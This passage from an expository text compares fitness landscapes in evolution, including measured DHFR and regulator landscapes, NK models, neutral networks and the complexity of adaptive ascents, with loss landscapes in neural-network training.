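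If K is 0, each site contributes independently and has one better state, so there is a single peak, and every mutation towards it raises fitness. If K is N − 1, every contribution depends on every site, so a single mutation replaces all N contributions with new random numbers, and neighbours have unrelated fitnesses. Biologists call this extreme the house-of-cards model.

The expected number of peaks in the house-of-cards model is easy to calculate. A genotype has N neighbours, and each of these N + 1 genotypes is equally likely to be the fittest, so the chance that it is a peak is 1/(N + 1). There are 2^N genotypes, which gives an expected

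2^N / (N + 1)

peaks. For N = 20 this is 1,048,576/21, or about 50,000. Increasing N adds peaks but makes them a smaller share of all genotypes, since each genotype has more neighbours that might be fitter.

Real DNA has four possible letters at each position, so a stretch of nine letters has 4⁹ = 262,144 versions, each with 27 neighbours. If fitness were assigned at random, about 262,144/28 = 9,362 of them would be peaks.

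### Measured landscapes

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) measured the fitness of 261,382 versions of one such stretch, 99.7 per cent of those possible. The stretch is in the gene for dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that the bacterium *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited the bacteria to carry every possible version, grew them together with the antibiotic in six parallel cultures, and calculated each version's fitness from how common it was before and after. Most versions produced an enzyme that barely worked. After removing the non-working versions that had no working neighbour, the team analysed a connected landscape of 135,178 versions.

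Two more experiments varied eight DNA letters at sites where regulatory proteins bind. In *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* (2024), Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner studied TetR, which switches off genes for antibiotic resistance. They placed the binding site next to a gene for a fluorescent protein, so that strong binding made the cell dim. They then sorted the cells by brightness and sequenced them. In *The adaptive landscapes of three global Escherichia coli transcriptional regulators* (2026), they applied the same method to CRP, Fis and IHF, each of which controls many genes.

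All three studies then simulated adaptive walks. A walk starts at a random genotype and repeatedly moves to a fitter neighbour until it reaches a peak. As in Gillespie and Orr's model, each beneficial mutation spreads through the whole population before the next one arises.

The table also gives the number of peaks after shuffling, which reassigns the measured values at random among the same genotypes. The two shuffled figures for DHFR come from *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes* (Li and Zhang, 2025). The larger figure is for shuffling all the genotypes, and the smaller is for shuffling only those with a working enzyme.

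| Landscape | Genotypes analysed | Peaks | Peaks after shuffling | High peaks | Walks ending at a high peak |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DHFR | 135,178 | 514 | 5,913 or 1,487 | 74 (14%) | 76.5% |
| TetR | 17,765 | 2,092 | 2,721 | 58 (2.8%) | 20% |
| CRP | 31,975 | 2,154 | 2,308 | 61 (2.8%) | 10% |
| Fis | 43,222 | 2,312 | 2,405 | 172 (7.4%) | 15% |
| IHF | 41,325 | 2,453 | 2,373 | 199 (8.1%) | 13% |

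The last column can't be used to rank the landscapes, because "high" is not defined the same way for all of them. For the regulators, a high peak is one that regulates more strongly than a reference site found in nature. For DHFR, it is a peak with one of two particular amino acids at position 27 of the enzyme, and these peaks have at least a hundred times the original resistance to trimethoprim. The regulator experiments also measured regulation strength, not fitness, so the walks rest on the assumption that stronger regulation is always better. Westmann and colleagues say that for TetR this assumption is most likely to hold where bacteria rarely encounter the antibiotic.

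### What the random controls show

In a complete landscape of eight DNA letters, each genotype has 24 neighbours, so even random fitness would make only 1 in 25 genotypes (4 per cent) a peak. In the TetR data about 12 per cent are peaks, and 15 per cent are when the fitness values are shuffled. Missing data probably explains the excess. On average, only about a third of a genotype's neighbours were measured, and a genotype counts as a peak if it beats those. The TetR team checked that the gaps were not concentrated among strong or weak sites, but evenly spread gaps also create false peaks. Measurement error creates them too. When the team treated small differences as noise, the number of peaks fell and the share of walks reaching a high peak rose to between 25 and 37 per cent.

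Comparing the real and shuffled landscapes is still fair, because both have the same gaps. For CRP, Fis and IHF, the number of peaks is close to that in the shuffled landscapes, and for IHF it is slightly higher. Yet walks on the real landscapes reached high peaks almost three times as often as walks on the shuffled ones. Two landscapes with the same number of peaks can therefore differ greatly in how often a population gets stuck at a low peak.

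Papkou and colleagues call the DHFR landscape highly rugged and say that a random landscape would have a similar number of peaks. Li and Zhang disagree, counting only 8.7 per cent as many peaks as in a fully shuffled landscape, or 34.6 per cent as many if only the genotypes with working enzymes are shuffled. Among all 261,382 measured genotypes, they found 4,055 peaks, 43 per cent of the number after shuffling. At least 3,500 of these peaks must be among the genotypes that Papkou's team left out. Nearly all of those genotypes have enzymes that barely work, and many of their peaks may be products of measurement error. The landscape without those genotypes is probably the better guide to adaptation, but it is far from random.

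Li and Zhang then tested whether high peaks were easy to reach in general. They repeated the walks on six measured landscapes, counting the top 14 per cent of peaks in each as high. The share of walks that reached a high peak ranged from 32.4 to 96.9 per cent. On house-of-cards landscapes, where fitness is random, it was about 25 per cent. That is the right baseline, rather than 14 per cent, because walks reach high peaks disproportionately often even when fitness is random. A low peak's neighbours are all lower still, and a climbing population soon moves above genotypes that low.

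Li and Zhang also used a model called Rough Mount Fuji, which adds random numbers to a smooth slope. As the random part grew from small to very large, the share of walks reaching a high peak fell from 96.3 to 26.4 per cent. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* (Li, Majic and Westmann, 2026) lists the coexistence of ruggedness and broad accessibility among the main findings of recent experiments. The measurements support the claim that the two can coexist, but Li and Zhang's results show that ruggedness still makes high peaks harder to reach.

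### How a rugged landscape can be easy to climb

In the DHFR landscape, the high peaks have much larger basins of attraction than the low ones. A peak's basin is the set of genotypes from which some path of beneficial mutations leads to it. The median basin contains 93,597 genotypes for a high peak and 28 for a low one. The basins also overlap, and 47.5 per cent of all genotypes have an uphill path to every one of the 74 high peaks.

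Uphill paths to the high peaks are also short and common. On a random landscape, a given five-step path to the highest peak rises all the way with a probability of 1 in 120, because the five genotypes before the peak can be ordered by fitness in 120 ways and only one of them rises at every step. In the DHFR landscape, 21 per cent of the shortest five-step paths to a high peak rise all the way. Papkou and colleagues counted only starting points with some uphill path to the peak, which raises their figure, but not by enough to explain the difference.

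Whether a population gets stuck depends largely on where it starts. When Papkou and colleagues ran 1,000 walks from each of 1,000 genotypes, no walk from 209 of the genotypes reached a high peak. If overall success was the same as in the main simulation, about 97 per cent of walks from the other genotypes reached one. Which high peak they reached was much harder to predict, since on average only 36 per cent of walks from the same genotype ended at the one reached most often.

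Routes around valleys, like the one through mutation C, mattered little for DHFR because most successful paths were nearly direct. Drift mattered more for the three *E. coli* regulators. In simulated populations of only 100 individuals, it sometimes carried a population across a valley, and between 18 and 21 per cent of walks reached a high peak. Always taking the most beneficial mutation reduced the success rate slightly.

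These studies cover very short stretches of DNA. Ruggedness may also vary with fitness. *Experimental Rugged Fitness Landscape in Protein Sequence Space* fitted a version of the NK model to part of a virus protein and found no local peaks in the lower half of the landscape but very many above it. A population could improve easily at first and get stuck later. For longer stretches, researchers have to rely on fitted models, which may be smoother than the real landscape. *Inferring protein fitness landscapes from laboratory evolution experiments* used one to predict the fitness of DHFR sequences 186 amino acids long, and all 1,600 simulated walks ended at the same peak. The sequence at that peak differs from the natural one at 79 positions, so the prediction goes far beyond the small part of the landscape that Papkou and colleagues measured.

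### Neutral networks

Many genotypes produce the same phenotype. A neutral network is a set of such genotypes connected by single mutations, so a population can move through it without any change in fitness. This lets the population reach neighbours that its original genotype did not have.

Srivastava, Louis and Martin (2026) extended the house-of-cards calculation to these networks in *Predicting the topography of fitness landscapes from the structure of genotype–phenotype maps*. If each phenotype has a random fitness, a network bordering ε other phenotypes is a peak with probability 1/(ε + 1), because it has to be fitter than all of them. A network that borders 50 other phenotypes therefore has a 1 in 51 chance of being a peak, however many genotypes it contains. Large networks tend to border more phenotypes, so they rarely trap a population at low fitness.

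A network's chance of being a peak therefore depends on how many different phenotypes border it, rather than on neutrality itself. A large network bordered by only two other phenotypes would have a one in three chance of being a peak. Srivastava and colleagues found that landscapes whose networks border few different phenotypes on average are unlikely to have an uphill path to the highest peak.

RNA molecules are a well-studied example. An RNA sequence folds into a shape as its letters pair up, and many sequences fold into the same shape. *The promiscuity and degeneracy of ten unique RNA base-pairing rules* (Goldbach, Martin and Wagner, 2026) models all 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters under ten possible pairing rules, with a random fitness for each shape. Under the three most favourable rules, which include the one most natural RNA follows, over 80 per cent of simulated populations found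 the highest peak. The other rules produced different networks of sequences, and fewer populations found the peak. Real fitness isn't assigned to shapes at random, so the result shows how the networks can help the search but doesn't measure how often natural RNA evolves to its best shape.

### Landscapes that change

A fitness landscape holds only for a particular environment. If the landscape changes with time or conditions, biologists call it a fitness seascape. The change may come from outside the population, as with a new drug, or from the population's own makeup, as in frequency-dependent selection.

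A temporary change in the environment can free a population trapped on a lower peak. In the example of reciprocal sign epistasis, a population at ab is stuck with a fitness of 1.00. Suppose the environment changes so that Ab has a fitness of 1.03 and AB 1.06, while ab stays at 1.00. The population can now acquire A and then B. When the old environment returns, the population is on the higher peak, with a fitness of 1.10. Its fitness rose at every step, though no single landscape describes all the steps.

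*Predictable properties of fitness landscapes induced by adaptational tradeoffs* models bacteria that can acquire ten mutations for drug resistance. At very low doses the only peak is the original type, and at very high doses it is the type with all ten mutations. At doses in between there are several peaks, and the population may not reach the highest. The order in which bacteria encounter different doses could therefore affect which peak they reach.

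Earlier chance events can also affect how a population fares later. The high DHFR peaks all give strong resistance to ordinary trimethoprim, but Papkou and colleagues note that some of the mutations found in them also protect against a modified version of the drug, while another does not. Populations that had done equally well against trimethoprim would then have different prospects against the modified drug.

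In SGD, the loss landscape changes slightly at every step because each step uses a different batch of data. A minimum for one batch is usually not a minimum for the next, which can help training leave a shallow valley.

### Saddle points in neural networks

The loss landscape of a neural network is continuous, so training might stop wherever the gradient is zero. With n parameters, such a point has n independent curvatures. At a minimum, all of them are normally positive, and a single negative one makes the point a saddle.

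If each curvature were positive or negative with equal probability, independently of the rest, only one stationary point in 2ⁿ would be a minimum, where n is the number of parameters. That is about one in a million for 20 parameters, and far fewer for the thousands or billions in a real network. Actual curvatures are not independent, and they are more often positive where the loss is low. In many random functions of many variables, nearly all stationary points with high values have some downward direction, and the minima have values close to the lowest.

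This is a good reason to expect saddles to far outnumber poor minima, but it does not prove that training avoids poor minima. A network's loss is not a random function, and some small networks have minima with a high loss. Saddles can also slow training, because the gradient is small near them.

### Low-loss paths and symmetries

Two training runs that start from different random parameters usually end at different points, and the loss may be high on the straight line between them. The two solutions may still lie in the same valley, connected by a curved path along which the loss stays low. In other cases, every path between two solutions crosses a region of higher loss. For example, a tiny network that multiplies its input by a and then by b, with the loss ½(ab − 1)², has zero loss at both (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Any continuous path between these points must pass through a point where a is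 zero, and the loss there is ½.

Adding a second hidden unit removes this barrier. (A hidden unit is one of the intermediate values that a network calculates between input and output.) Let the new unit multiply the input by c and then by d, so that the loss is ½(ab + cd − 1)². The parameters (a, b, c, d) can now go from (1, 1, 0, 0) to (−1, −1, 0, 0) without any loss:

1. Raise c from 0 to 1, which has no effect because d is 0.
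2. Lower b from 1 to 0 while raising d from 0 to 1, so that the second unit takes over.
3. Change a from 1 to −1, which has no effect because b is 0.
4. Lower b from 0 to −1 while lowering d from 1 to 0, so that the first unit takes over again.
5. Lower c to 0.

Like mutation C in the genotype example, the spare unit provides a way round a barrier that exists when fewer things can change. Large networks have many spare parameters, which helps explain why low-loss paths are often easy to find.

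Some apparent barriers come only from symmetries, which are changes to the parameters that leave the network's output the same. Swapping the two hidden units turns (1, 1, 0, 0) into (0, 0, 1, 1). The two networks compute the same function, but halfway along the straight line between them every parameter is ½, the output is half of what it should be, and the loss is ⅛. The units in a layer of 50 can be ordered in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ ways, so every solution has an enormous number of copies. To find out whether two networks really differ, researchers should first reorder the units of one to match the other as closely as possible.

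Other symmetries are continuous. Doubling a and halving b leaves their product the same, so each solution belongs to a curve of equally good ones. These curves are like neutral networks in that moving along them does not change the score.

*Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (Yu and Morozov, 2026) cites earlier studies in which low-loss paths connected separately trained solutions, and others in which a central solution had such paths to all the rest. In their own experiment, Yu and Morozov tested whether the training method matters. They trained four kinds of small network on images of handwritten digits, using either SGD or a quasi-Newton method, which approximates the curvature of the loss. For each network and method, they ran training from 75 random starting points and kept the 48 solutions with the lowest training loss.

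The search for a path between two solutions started with a straight line and bent it by adding up to ten waves, which were adjusted to reduce the loss at 50 points along it. The height of the barrier was the highest loss among those points. Barriers between SGD solutions tended to be lower than those between quasi-Newton solutions, even when training stopped early to give similar performance on new images. If training continued, the quasi-Newton method reached deeper minima that SGD did not find, but these performed worse on new images.

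The paths show that SGD solutions are well connected, but the evidence for barriers is weaker because a more flexible search might find a lower route. The experiment also doesn't show that using curvature caused the difference. SGD used batches of 64 images, while the quasi-Newton method used all the images at once, so the noise in SGD could be responsible. A later section covers how noise affects the choice between flat and sharp solutions.

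### Where the comparison fails

A genotype has a definite list of neighbours because nothing exists halfway between two DNA letters. Papkou and colleagues could therefore identify a peak by comparing a genotype with at most 27 others. A network's parameters can change by any amount in any combination, so it has no such list. Researchers instead have to calculate slopes and curvatures, and in a large network they can rarely calculate the curvature in every direction.

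Continuity also gives training an advantage. Backpropagation combines information about all the parameters into one step, whereas evolution depends on particular mutations occurring. In the tiny network, training can keep the output constant by lowering b and raising d together. Two mutations that compensate for each other would normally arise one at a time, and an organism with only the first would be less fit.

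However, the contrast between a few neighbours and millions of directions comes partly from the design of the experiments. The *E. coli* genome has about 4.6 million DNA letters, so a bacterium has nearly 14 million neighbours that differ by one letter. Some of them might offer a way off a peak that looks isolated when only eight or nine letters vary. Most mutations elsewhere in the genome do not affect the enzyme or binding site being studied, so the extra neighbours may help less than one would expect from their number.

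### Two-dimensional pictures

Drawings of landscapes usually show hills and valleys above a two-dimensional plane, which can hide the features that determine whether a process gets stuck. Suppose a network has 10,000 parameters and training has reached a saddle where the curvature is +1 in 9,900 directions and −1 in the other 100. The curvature along a randomly chosen direction is close to the average, 0.98. A plot of the loss along two random directions will therefore almost always show a bowl, as if training had reached a minimum, even though the loss decreases in 100 independent directions.

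A plot can also show barriers that a process could easily avoid. If a plane through the loss landscape contains two solutions, a plot of it includes the straight line between them but may miss a low-loss path that leaves the plane. Nearly half of the DHFR genotypes have uphill paths to all 74 high peaks, but a map of hills makes each place seem to belong to only one peak.

Plots that compress many dimensions into two can mislead in a different way, by placing neighbouring genotypes far apart. In such a plot of the TetR data, the genotypes form two separate clouds. Westmann and colleagues found that the clouds differ mainly in whether the binding site has a G at one position, so a single mutation can take a population from one to the other, although the gap may look hard to cross.

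## Estimating whether an optimum can be reached in time

A climbing process can fall short of the best result by stopping at a low peak. It can also fail to reach any peak in the time available, even on a landscape that has only one. Every climb on a finite landscape eventually ends, and Kaznatcheev (2013) points out in *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* that biologists have therefore assumed that populations are already at a peak. Justifying that assumption also requires estimating how long the climb takes.

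A walk on a rugged landscape can reach a local optimum quickly. In the house-of-cards model, each step to a random fitter neighbour roughly halves the share of genotypes that are fitter still, so with 1,000 loci a walk typically gets stuck in fewer than ten steps. A very long climb requires a more orderly landscape, in which many uphill steps remain after each one taken.

In computer science, local search is any method that repeatedly moves to a better neighbour, and an ascent is the sequence of moves up to a peak. The adaptive walks in the previous section are ascents. How long an ascent takes depends on the number of steps and the wait for each one. Suppose a population of a million needs one particular mutation, which has an advantage of 1 per cent and occurs in one in a billion births. The mutation arises about once in 1,000 generations, and by Haldane's calculation only about one copy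 in 50 escapes early extinction, so the average wait is about 50,000 generations. If any of 100 such mutations would work, the wait falls to about 500 generations.

### A rising path through every corner

Cohen, Jeavons and colleagues (2026), in *Binary constraints on one additional variable can create exponential ascents*, describe a construction that Klee and Minty devised in the 1970s, in which an ascent visits every possible state. With three loci and two alleles at each, written 0 and 1, there are eight genotypes, which form the corners of a cube:

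| Fitness | Genotype | Fitter neighbours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 000 | 100, 010, 001 |
| 1 | 100 | 110, 101 |
| 2 | 110 | 010, 111 |
| 3 | 010 | 011 |
| 4 | 011 | 111, 001 |
| 5 | 111 | 101 |
| 6 | 101 | 001 |
| 7 | 001 | None |

Each genotype is one mutation away from the next, so a population can move through the whole table in seven steps. The first four genotypes have 0 at the third locus. The last four repeat them in reverse order but have 1 at the third locus. Adding a fourth locus in the same way gives an ascent of 15 steps, and n loci give 2ⁿ − 1. With 100 loci, that is about 10³⁰ steps.

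The landscape has a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis. Kaznatcheev shows that on any such landscape, every genotype has an ascent to the peak that changes only the loci where the two differ. Here, a single mutation leads from 000 to 001.

A population won't necessarily follow a long ascent just because one exists. Starting from 000, a walk that always moves to the fittest neighbour takes one step, and a walk that chooses at random among the fitter neighbours takes about 3.1 on average.

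### Kaznatcheev's results

Random choice can fail too. Kaznatcheev adapts a theorem by Jiří Matoušek and Tibor Szabó, who constructed landscapes with one peak, no reciprocal sign epistasis and a direct path from every genotype. A walk that starts at a random genotype and chooses fitter neighbours at random will almost certainly take at least

e^(c·n^(1/3))

steps to reach the peak, where n is the number of loci and c is a positive constant. This eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, but at realistic sizes a lot depends on c. With a million loci, the formula gives about 10⁴³ steps if c is 1 and only about 22,000 if c is 0.1.

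His other main result is about how hard it is to find any peak, by any method. The complexity class PLS, short for polynomial local search, contains problems in which the task is to find a candidate with no better neighbour. For each of these problems, a computer can quickly produce a first candidate, score any candidate, and either find a better neighbour or confirm there is none. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, which grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A problem is PLS-complete if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

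Kaznatcheev proves that finding a peak in the NK model is PLS-complete when K is 2 or more. His proof starts from a known PLS-complete problem, in which many weighted conditions, each involving two yes-or-no variables, may conflict. He gives every variable a locus and every condition a locus linked to its two variables, so the peaks of the landscape correspond to the solutions of the original problem. When K is 0 or 1, a computer can find even the highest peak in polynomial time.

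If the standard belief is right, no process that a computer can simulate efficiently, including evolution with sex, recombination and drift, will quickly find a peak on every NK landscape with K = 2. For processes that only move to fitter neighbours, Kaznatcheev proves without relying on that belief that some of these landscapes have starting genotypes from which every ascent is exponentially long. This means that the number of steps multiplies by a roughly constant factor each time the landscape grows by a fixed number of loci.

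### Which interactions make a landscape hard

PLS-completeness concerns the worst landscapes in a large family. To see what makes a landscape hard, researchers draw a network that links loci whose effects on fitness interact. Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026), in *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, summarise the known bounds for d loci with two alleles each. If the loci act independently, each changes at most once, so every ascent has at most d steps. If they interact in pairs and the network is a tree, with no closed loops, every ascent has at most d(d + 1)/2 steps, or 5,050 for 100 loci.

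For networks with loops, the important measure is pathwidth. It is defined by arranging the loci in a row of overlapping groups, so that any two loci that interact share at least one group and the groups containing any given locus are consecutive. The pathwidth is one less than the size of the largest group, in the arrangement that makes that group smallest. A chain in which each locus interacts only with the next can be arranged in groups of two, so its pathwidth is 1.

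The table combines these results with those Cohen and colleagues collected. The last column gives the length of the shortest ascent from the worst starting point.

| Interactions among d loci | Longest ascent | Always taking the best step | Shortest ascent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | d | d | d |
| Pairs forming a tree | d(d + 1)/2 | Proportional to d² | d |
| Pathwidth up to 2 | Exponential | Exponential | Unknown |
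| Pathwidth up to 3 | Exponential | Exponential | Exponential |

Kaznatcheev and Volgering prove the last entry with a chain of blocks of eight loci. The first block makes four changes, which set off the full sequence of changes in the rest of the chain. After that sequence finishes, the first block makes four more changes, which send the rest of the chain back to its starting state, and then two final changes. Adding a block therefore doubles the length of the ascent and adds ten steps, so m blocks need 10(2ᵐ − 1) steps. Only one ascent is possible from the chosen starting genotype, and with 240 loci it takes about 10.7 billion steps.

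Some ascents can be much longer than others. Cohen and colleagues build networks of triangles that share one central locus. With 101 loci, one ascent takes 335,544,311 steps, but every starting point also has an ascent of at most 302 steps.

The path a population takes uphill may depend on which of the available beneficial mutations spreads at each step. Kaznatcheev and Vazquez Alferez (2024), in *When is local search both effective and efficient?*, study landscapes in which the better allele at each locus depends only on loci that come earlier in some ordering. Always taking the mutation that raises fitness most can require exponentially many steps on these landscapes, while choosing a beneficial mutation at random is efficient. Until the population reaches the peak, at least one locus has the worse allele while all the loci before it have their final alleles. Once that locus changes to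 its better allele, it never changes back. With n loci, there are at most n beneficial mutations to choose from, so random choice makes this change within n steps on average, and the whole climb takes at most about n² steps on average.

The limit for trees may also fail in biology, because it assumes two alleles at each locus and a DNA site can hold any of four bases. *Representing Fitness Landscapes by Valued Constraints* (Kaznatcheev, Cohen and Jeavons, 2019) shows that with three alleles per locus, even a simple chain of interactions can have an exponentially long ascent.

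### Valiant's evolvability

Leslie Valiant asks a different question about time, namely which useful functions evolution can build with realistic numbers of organisms and generations. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, supposes that for every combination of conditions x there is a best response f(x), either +1 or −1, such as making a protein or not making it. The organism's actual response is r(x). Its performance is

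Perf(r) = Σ f(x)r(x)D(x),

where D(x) is how often the conditions occur. Performance is 1 if every response is right and 0 if half of them are.

In each generation, evolution produces a limited number of variants, and each goes through a limited number of experiences. If some variant performs detectably better than the current one, such a variant replaces it; otherwise, one that performs about as well does. A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to perfect performance from any starting point, and if the population size, number of experiences and number of generations it needs all grow at most polynomially with the number of conditions and the required accuracy.

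Selection is a restricted form of learning because it responds only to total performance, whereas a general learning algorithm can examine each example and work out what went wrong. Valiant proves that this restriction matters by comparing two classes of functions, assuming every combination of conditions is equally common.

A monotone conjunction is +1 only when all the conditions in some set hold. Suppose the right set is conditions 1, 2 and 3, and an organism starts by always responding +1. It is right one time in eight, so its performance is −0.75. Responding +1 only when condition 4 holds raises this to 0 because it prevents many wrong +1 responses, even though condition 4 is irrelevant. Requiring condition 1 as well raises it to 0.5. Partial progress raises performance, and Valiant proves that monotone conjunctions are evolvable.

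A parity function is +1 when an odd number of the conditions in some set hold, and −1 otherwise. If the organism has the wrong set, even by one condition, it is right exactly half the time, which gives it a score of 0. With 20 conditions there are about a million possible sets, and all but one get this same score, so selection cannot favour sets that are closer to the right one. Changing how the organism represents its guesses does not help, because Valiant's result holds for every representation. Yet an ordinary algorithm can easily learn parity from individual examples by solving linear equations.

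Later work both extended and limited what is known to be evolvable. Diochnos (2021), in *On the Evolvability of Monotone Conjunctions with an Evolutionary Mutation Mechanism*, cites his earlier proof that Valiant's procedure still works if each condition holds independently with the same probability, whatever its value. Computer scientists have also proved that conjunctions are not evolvable under every possible distribution of conditions if each response counts only as right or wrong. If organisms can give graded responses and fitness penalises near misses less than large errors, a broader class of functions, which compare a weighted sum of conditions with a threshold, is evolvable under any distribution, provided the cases are clearly separated. What evolution can reach therefore depends partly on how finely fitness distinguishes between imperfect organisms.

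### Training neural networks

Training is also hard in the worst case. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved in 1988 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a network with two hidden units and one output unit, each giving only 0 or 1, can fit a set of examples. No polynomial-time algorithm is known for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

The proof concerns a fixed, tiny network and allows any training data. Networks with spare units are much easier to fit, and for very wide networks there are guarantees that gradient descent will fit the training data. Under gradient descent with squared loss and very small steps, the vector r of the network's errors on its training examples changes at the rate −Ar. The entries of the matrix A measure how much a parameter change that alters one example's output also alters another's. In a very wide network with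 suitable random starting values, each parameter has to move only slightly, so A stays almost constant. If A's smallest eigenvalue λ is positive, every pattern of errors shrinks at least as fast as e^(−λt), where t is training time.

The proofs typically require the network's width to be a high power of the number of examples, far more than in real networks, and they assume that no two inputs are too similar. They also apply to networks whose internal features hardly change, whereas practical networks learn new features. Even when these conditions hold, training can be slow. If λ is 0.01, the errors halve within about 69 units of time, but if λ is 0.000001, halving them could take about 693,000.

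A weaker guarantee applies much more widely. With a learning rate of 1/K, where K is the upper limit on curvature from the earlier section on Lyapunov functions, each step lowers the loss by at least |g|²/2K, where g is the gradient. Loss cannot fall below zero, so if it starts at L₀, at most 2KL₀/ε² steps can have a gradient longer than ε. With K = 10, L₀ = 2 and ε = 0.1, that is 4,000 steps, however many parameters there are. Training therefore soon reaches a point where the loss is nearly flat, but this point could be a saddle or a plateau with a high loss. Large parity functions produce such plateaus, because the average gradient barely depends on which inputs determine the parity.

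Training may be easier in practice than in the worst case partly because spare parameters provide ways around barriers, which would fit Yu and Morozov's 2026 results. Starting from an extensively trained model probably helps too, as in Qiu and colleagues' 2025 experiments. Engineers also keep the designs, starting values and learning rates that train well, so the networks in use are far from a random sample of training problems. None of this proves that a new network will train successfully.

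### Whether hard landscapes occur in nature

Evolution might also avoid the worst cases, since a mathematician chose every interaction in the hard landscapes to make them hard. Kaznatcheev (2019), in *Computational Complexity as an Ultimate Constraint on Evolution*, suggests natural candidates for hard landscapes, from single genes to organisms with costly learning, but treats how common such landscapes are as an open empirical question. Strimbu (2019), in *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems*, simulated a landscape that is provably hard if the fittest mutant always wins. It seemed to stay hard under more realistic rules, but it was still a designed landscape.

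The size of the fitness gains is a stronger reason for doubt. Every step in Kaznatcheev and Volgering's chain raises fitness by at least one unit. If all 10.7 billion steps together only doubled fitness, the average step would have an advantage of less than one in ten billion. Drift outweighs selection when an advantage is much smaller than one divided by the population size, so only an enormous population could follow the path reliably. Just 70 successive improvements of 1 per cent double fitness, so a long climb must consist mostly of tiny improvements unless total fitness can rise enormously.

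This limits what the hardness results imply, but populations may still fail to reach peaks. A million improvements, each raising fitness by one part in a million, would together multiply fitness by about 2.7, so a population that stopped before making them would be well below the peak.

Richard Lenski's long-running experiment with *E. coli* shows how hard it is to tell why a population climbs slowly. Kaznatcheev notes that the bacteria were still gaining fitness after 50,000 generations in a constant environment, which is good evidence that they had not quickly reached a peak. But Lenski estimated that as few as 100 beneficial point mutations had spread in the first 20,000 generations. A genome with millions of letters could supply that many even if every mutation acted independently, so the experiment does not show that the landscape is hard.

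Reversals would be better evidence, because on a landscape with two alleles per locus, an ascent with more steps than loci has to change some locus more than once, and an exponentially long one has to change some loci a huge number of times. Researchers could sequence populations throughout a long experiment in a constant environment and look for sites that keep switching back and forth. They would then have to compete the genotypes against each other to check that each switch was beneficial, since drift can also reverse a mutation. They could also measure how much longer simulated walks get as sites are added to a landscape. The complete landscapes available in 2013 had at most six loci, too few to reveal a trend, and even the nine-letter DHFR landscape provides only one data point. Most successful paths on the DHFR landscape were nearly direct, which is evidence against hardness at that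 scale.

### Adaptation as evidence of an optimum

A trait that works well is evidence that selection has improved it, but not that it can't be improved further. Kaznatcheev recommends saying that organisms are "adapting to" their environment rather than "adapted for" it.

Researchers can test directly whether a population is at a peak. A gene of 1,000 letters has 3,000 single-letter mutants, and researchers can compete all of them against the original. If they can detect advantages down to 0.1 per cent and find none, they have ruled out larger gains from single-letter mutations in that gene, but not smaller gains or gains from mutations elsewhere. A low training loss doesn't show that a model has reached a minimum either, since developers often stop training while the loss is still falling. They can train for longer to see how much further it falls, but a period without progress could be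 a plateau rather than a minimum.

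## Finding which solution noise and step size favour

A population on a fitness peak keeps producing mutants, and a training run keeps taking steps after the loss has almost stopped falling. In the long run, this movement affects which solutions the process reaches. A population may spend most of its time at genotypes below the highest peak, and a training run may settle in one part of a valley even though the loss is just as low elsewhere in it. In several cases, researchers can write down the quantity that the process in effect optimises, which differs from fitness or loss.

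### Drift and the number of genotypes

Suppose that, as in Gillespie and Orr's model, mutations are rare enough for the population to have one genotype at a time. Here, however, harmful mutations sometimes spread by chance, so the population never settles for good. Sella and Hirsh (2005), in *The application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, derived the share of time that it spends at each genotype in the long run. If mutation between any two neighbours is equally likely in both directions, the share for a genotype with fitness f is proportional to

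f^k,

where k grows with the size of the population.

Manhart, Haldane and Morozov (2012), in *A universal scaling law determines time reversibility and steady state of substitutions*, explain where the power comes from. In the Moran model, one individual reproduces and one dies at each step. A single mutant with r times the fitness of the other N − 1 individuals takes over with probability

(1 − 1/r) / (1 − r^(−N)).

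Dividing this by the probability of the opposite change, with 1/r in place of r, gives exactly r^(N−1). In the long run, moves from the worse genotype to the better one must be as frequent as moves back, so the population spends r^(N−1) times as long at the better one. The power k is therefore N − 1. In the Wright–Fisher model, where all individuals reproduce at once, k is about 2(N − 1), an approximation that is accurate to within 5 per cent for fitness ratios between about 0.1 and 10.

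Suppose one genotype has fitness 1.01 and 1,000 others have fitness 1. If k is 100, the best genotype has a weight of 1.01¹⁰⁰, or about 2.7, against a total of 1,000 for the others, so the population spends 0.3 per cent of its time there. If k is 1,000, the weight is about 21,000 and the population spends 95 per cent of its time there. It divides its time equally between the best genotype and all the others when k is about 694. Selection favours the best genotype in every case, but in a small population the others have more total weight because there are so many of them.

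Sella and Hirsh call the quantity that combines these two effects free fitness. It is the average log fitness plus 1/k times the entropy, which measures how widely the probability is spread over genotypes. For 1,000 equally likely genotypes, the entropy is ln 1,000, or 6.9. When k is 100, the entropy term is 0.069, far more than the best genotype's advantage of 0.00995 in log fitness. When k is 1,000, the term is 0.0069, which is less than that advantage. In *On the application of statistical physics to evolutionary biology*, Barton and Coe (2009) compare population size to the inverse of temperature, because a small population wanders among genotypes much as a hot system wanders among states of different energy.

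Free fitness passes both checks for a Lyapunov function when applied to a large collection of populations evolving independently, because it never falls and is highest in the long-run distribution. Average fitness fails because it can fall. For example, if every population starts at the best genotype and k is 100, nearly all of them eventually leave it. Neither quantity rises steadily over a single population's history.

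Sella and Hirsh also found that beneficial and harmful mutations spread equally often in the long run. A biologist who counts only the beneficial ones could therefore wrongly conclude that a population is still improving.

The formula gives the genotypes' long-run shares but not the time needed to reach them. A deep valley between two genotypes leaves those shares unchanged but may make the crossing take longer than the species lasts. The formula also requires mutation to be rare. For a stretch of L letters in a population of N individuals, Manhart and colleagues give a limit of about 1/(LN ln N) mutations per letter per generation, which is roughly 1 in 70,000 for ten letters and 1,000 individuals.

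### Survival of the flattest

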